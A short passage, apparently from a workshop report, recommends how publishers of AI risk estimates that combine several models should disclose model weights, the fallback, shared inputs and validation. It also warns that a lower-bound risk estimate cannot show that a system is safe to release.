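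The publisher should list each model's estimate and weight, and say who chose the weights and whether they had already seen the estimates. If the worked example's estimates and fallback stay fixed, changing the weights on the three structures can produce any total from 1.9% to 19%, so someone who sets the weights after seeing the estimates can choose the total within that range. Readers also need to know which models the analysts tried and left out.

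The publisher should report the fallback separately and list the inputs that several models share. Showing how the total changes when one of these inputs changes is more useful than showing a narrow margin of error around the average. The publisher should also identify which parts of each model have been tested against real outcomes and which observations would change the weights.

Finally, the estimate has to suit its use. Workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a limited set of scenarios. A lower bound can help an official compare precautions, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release.
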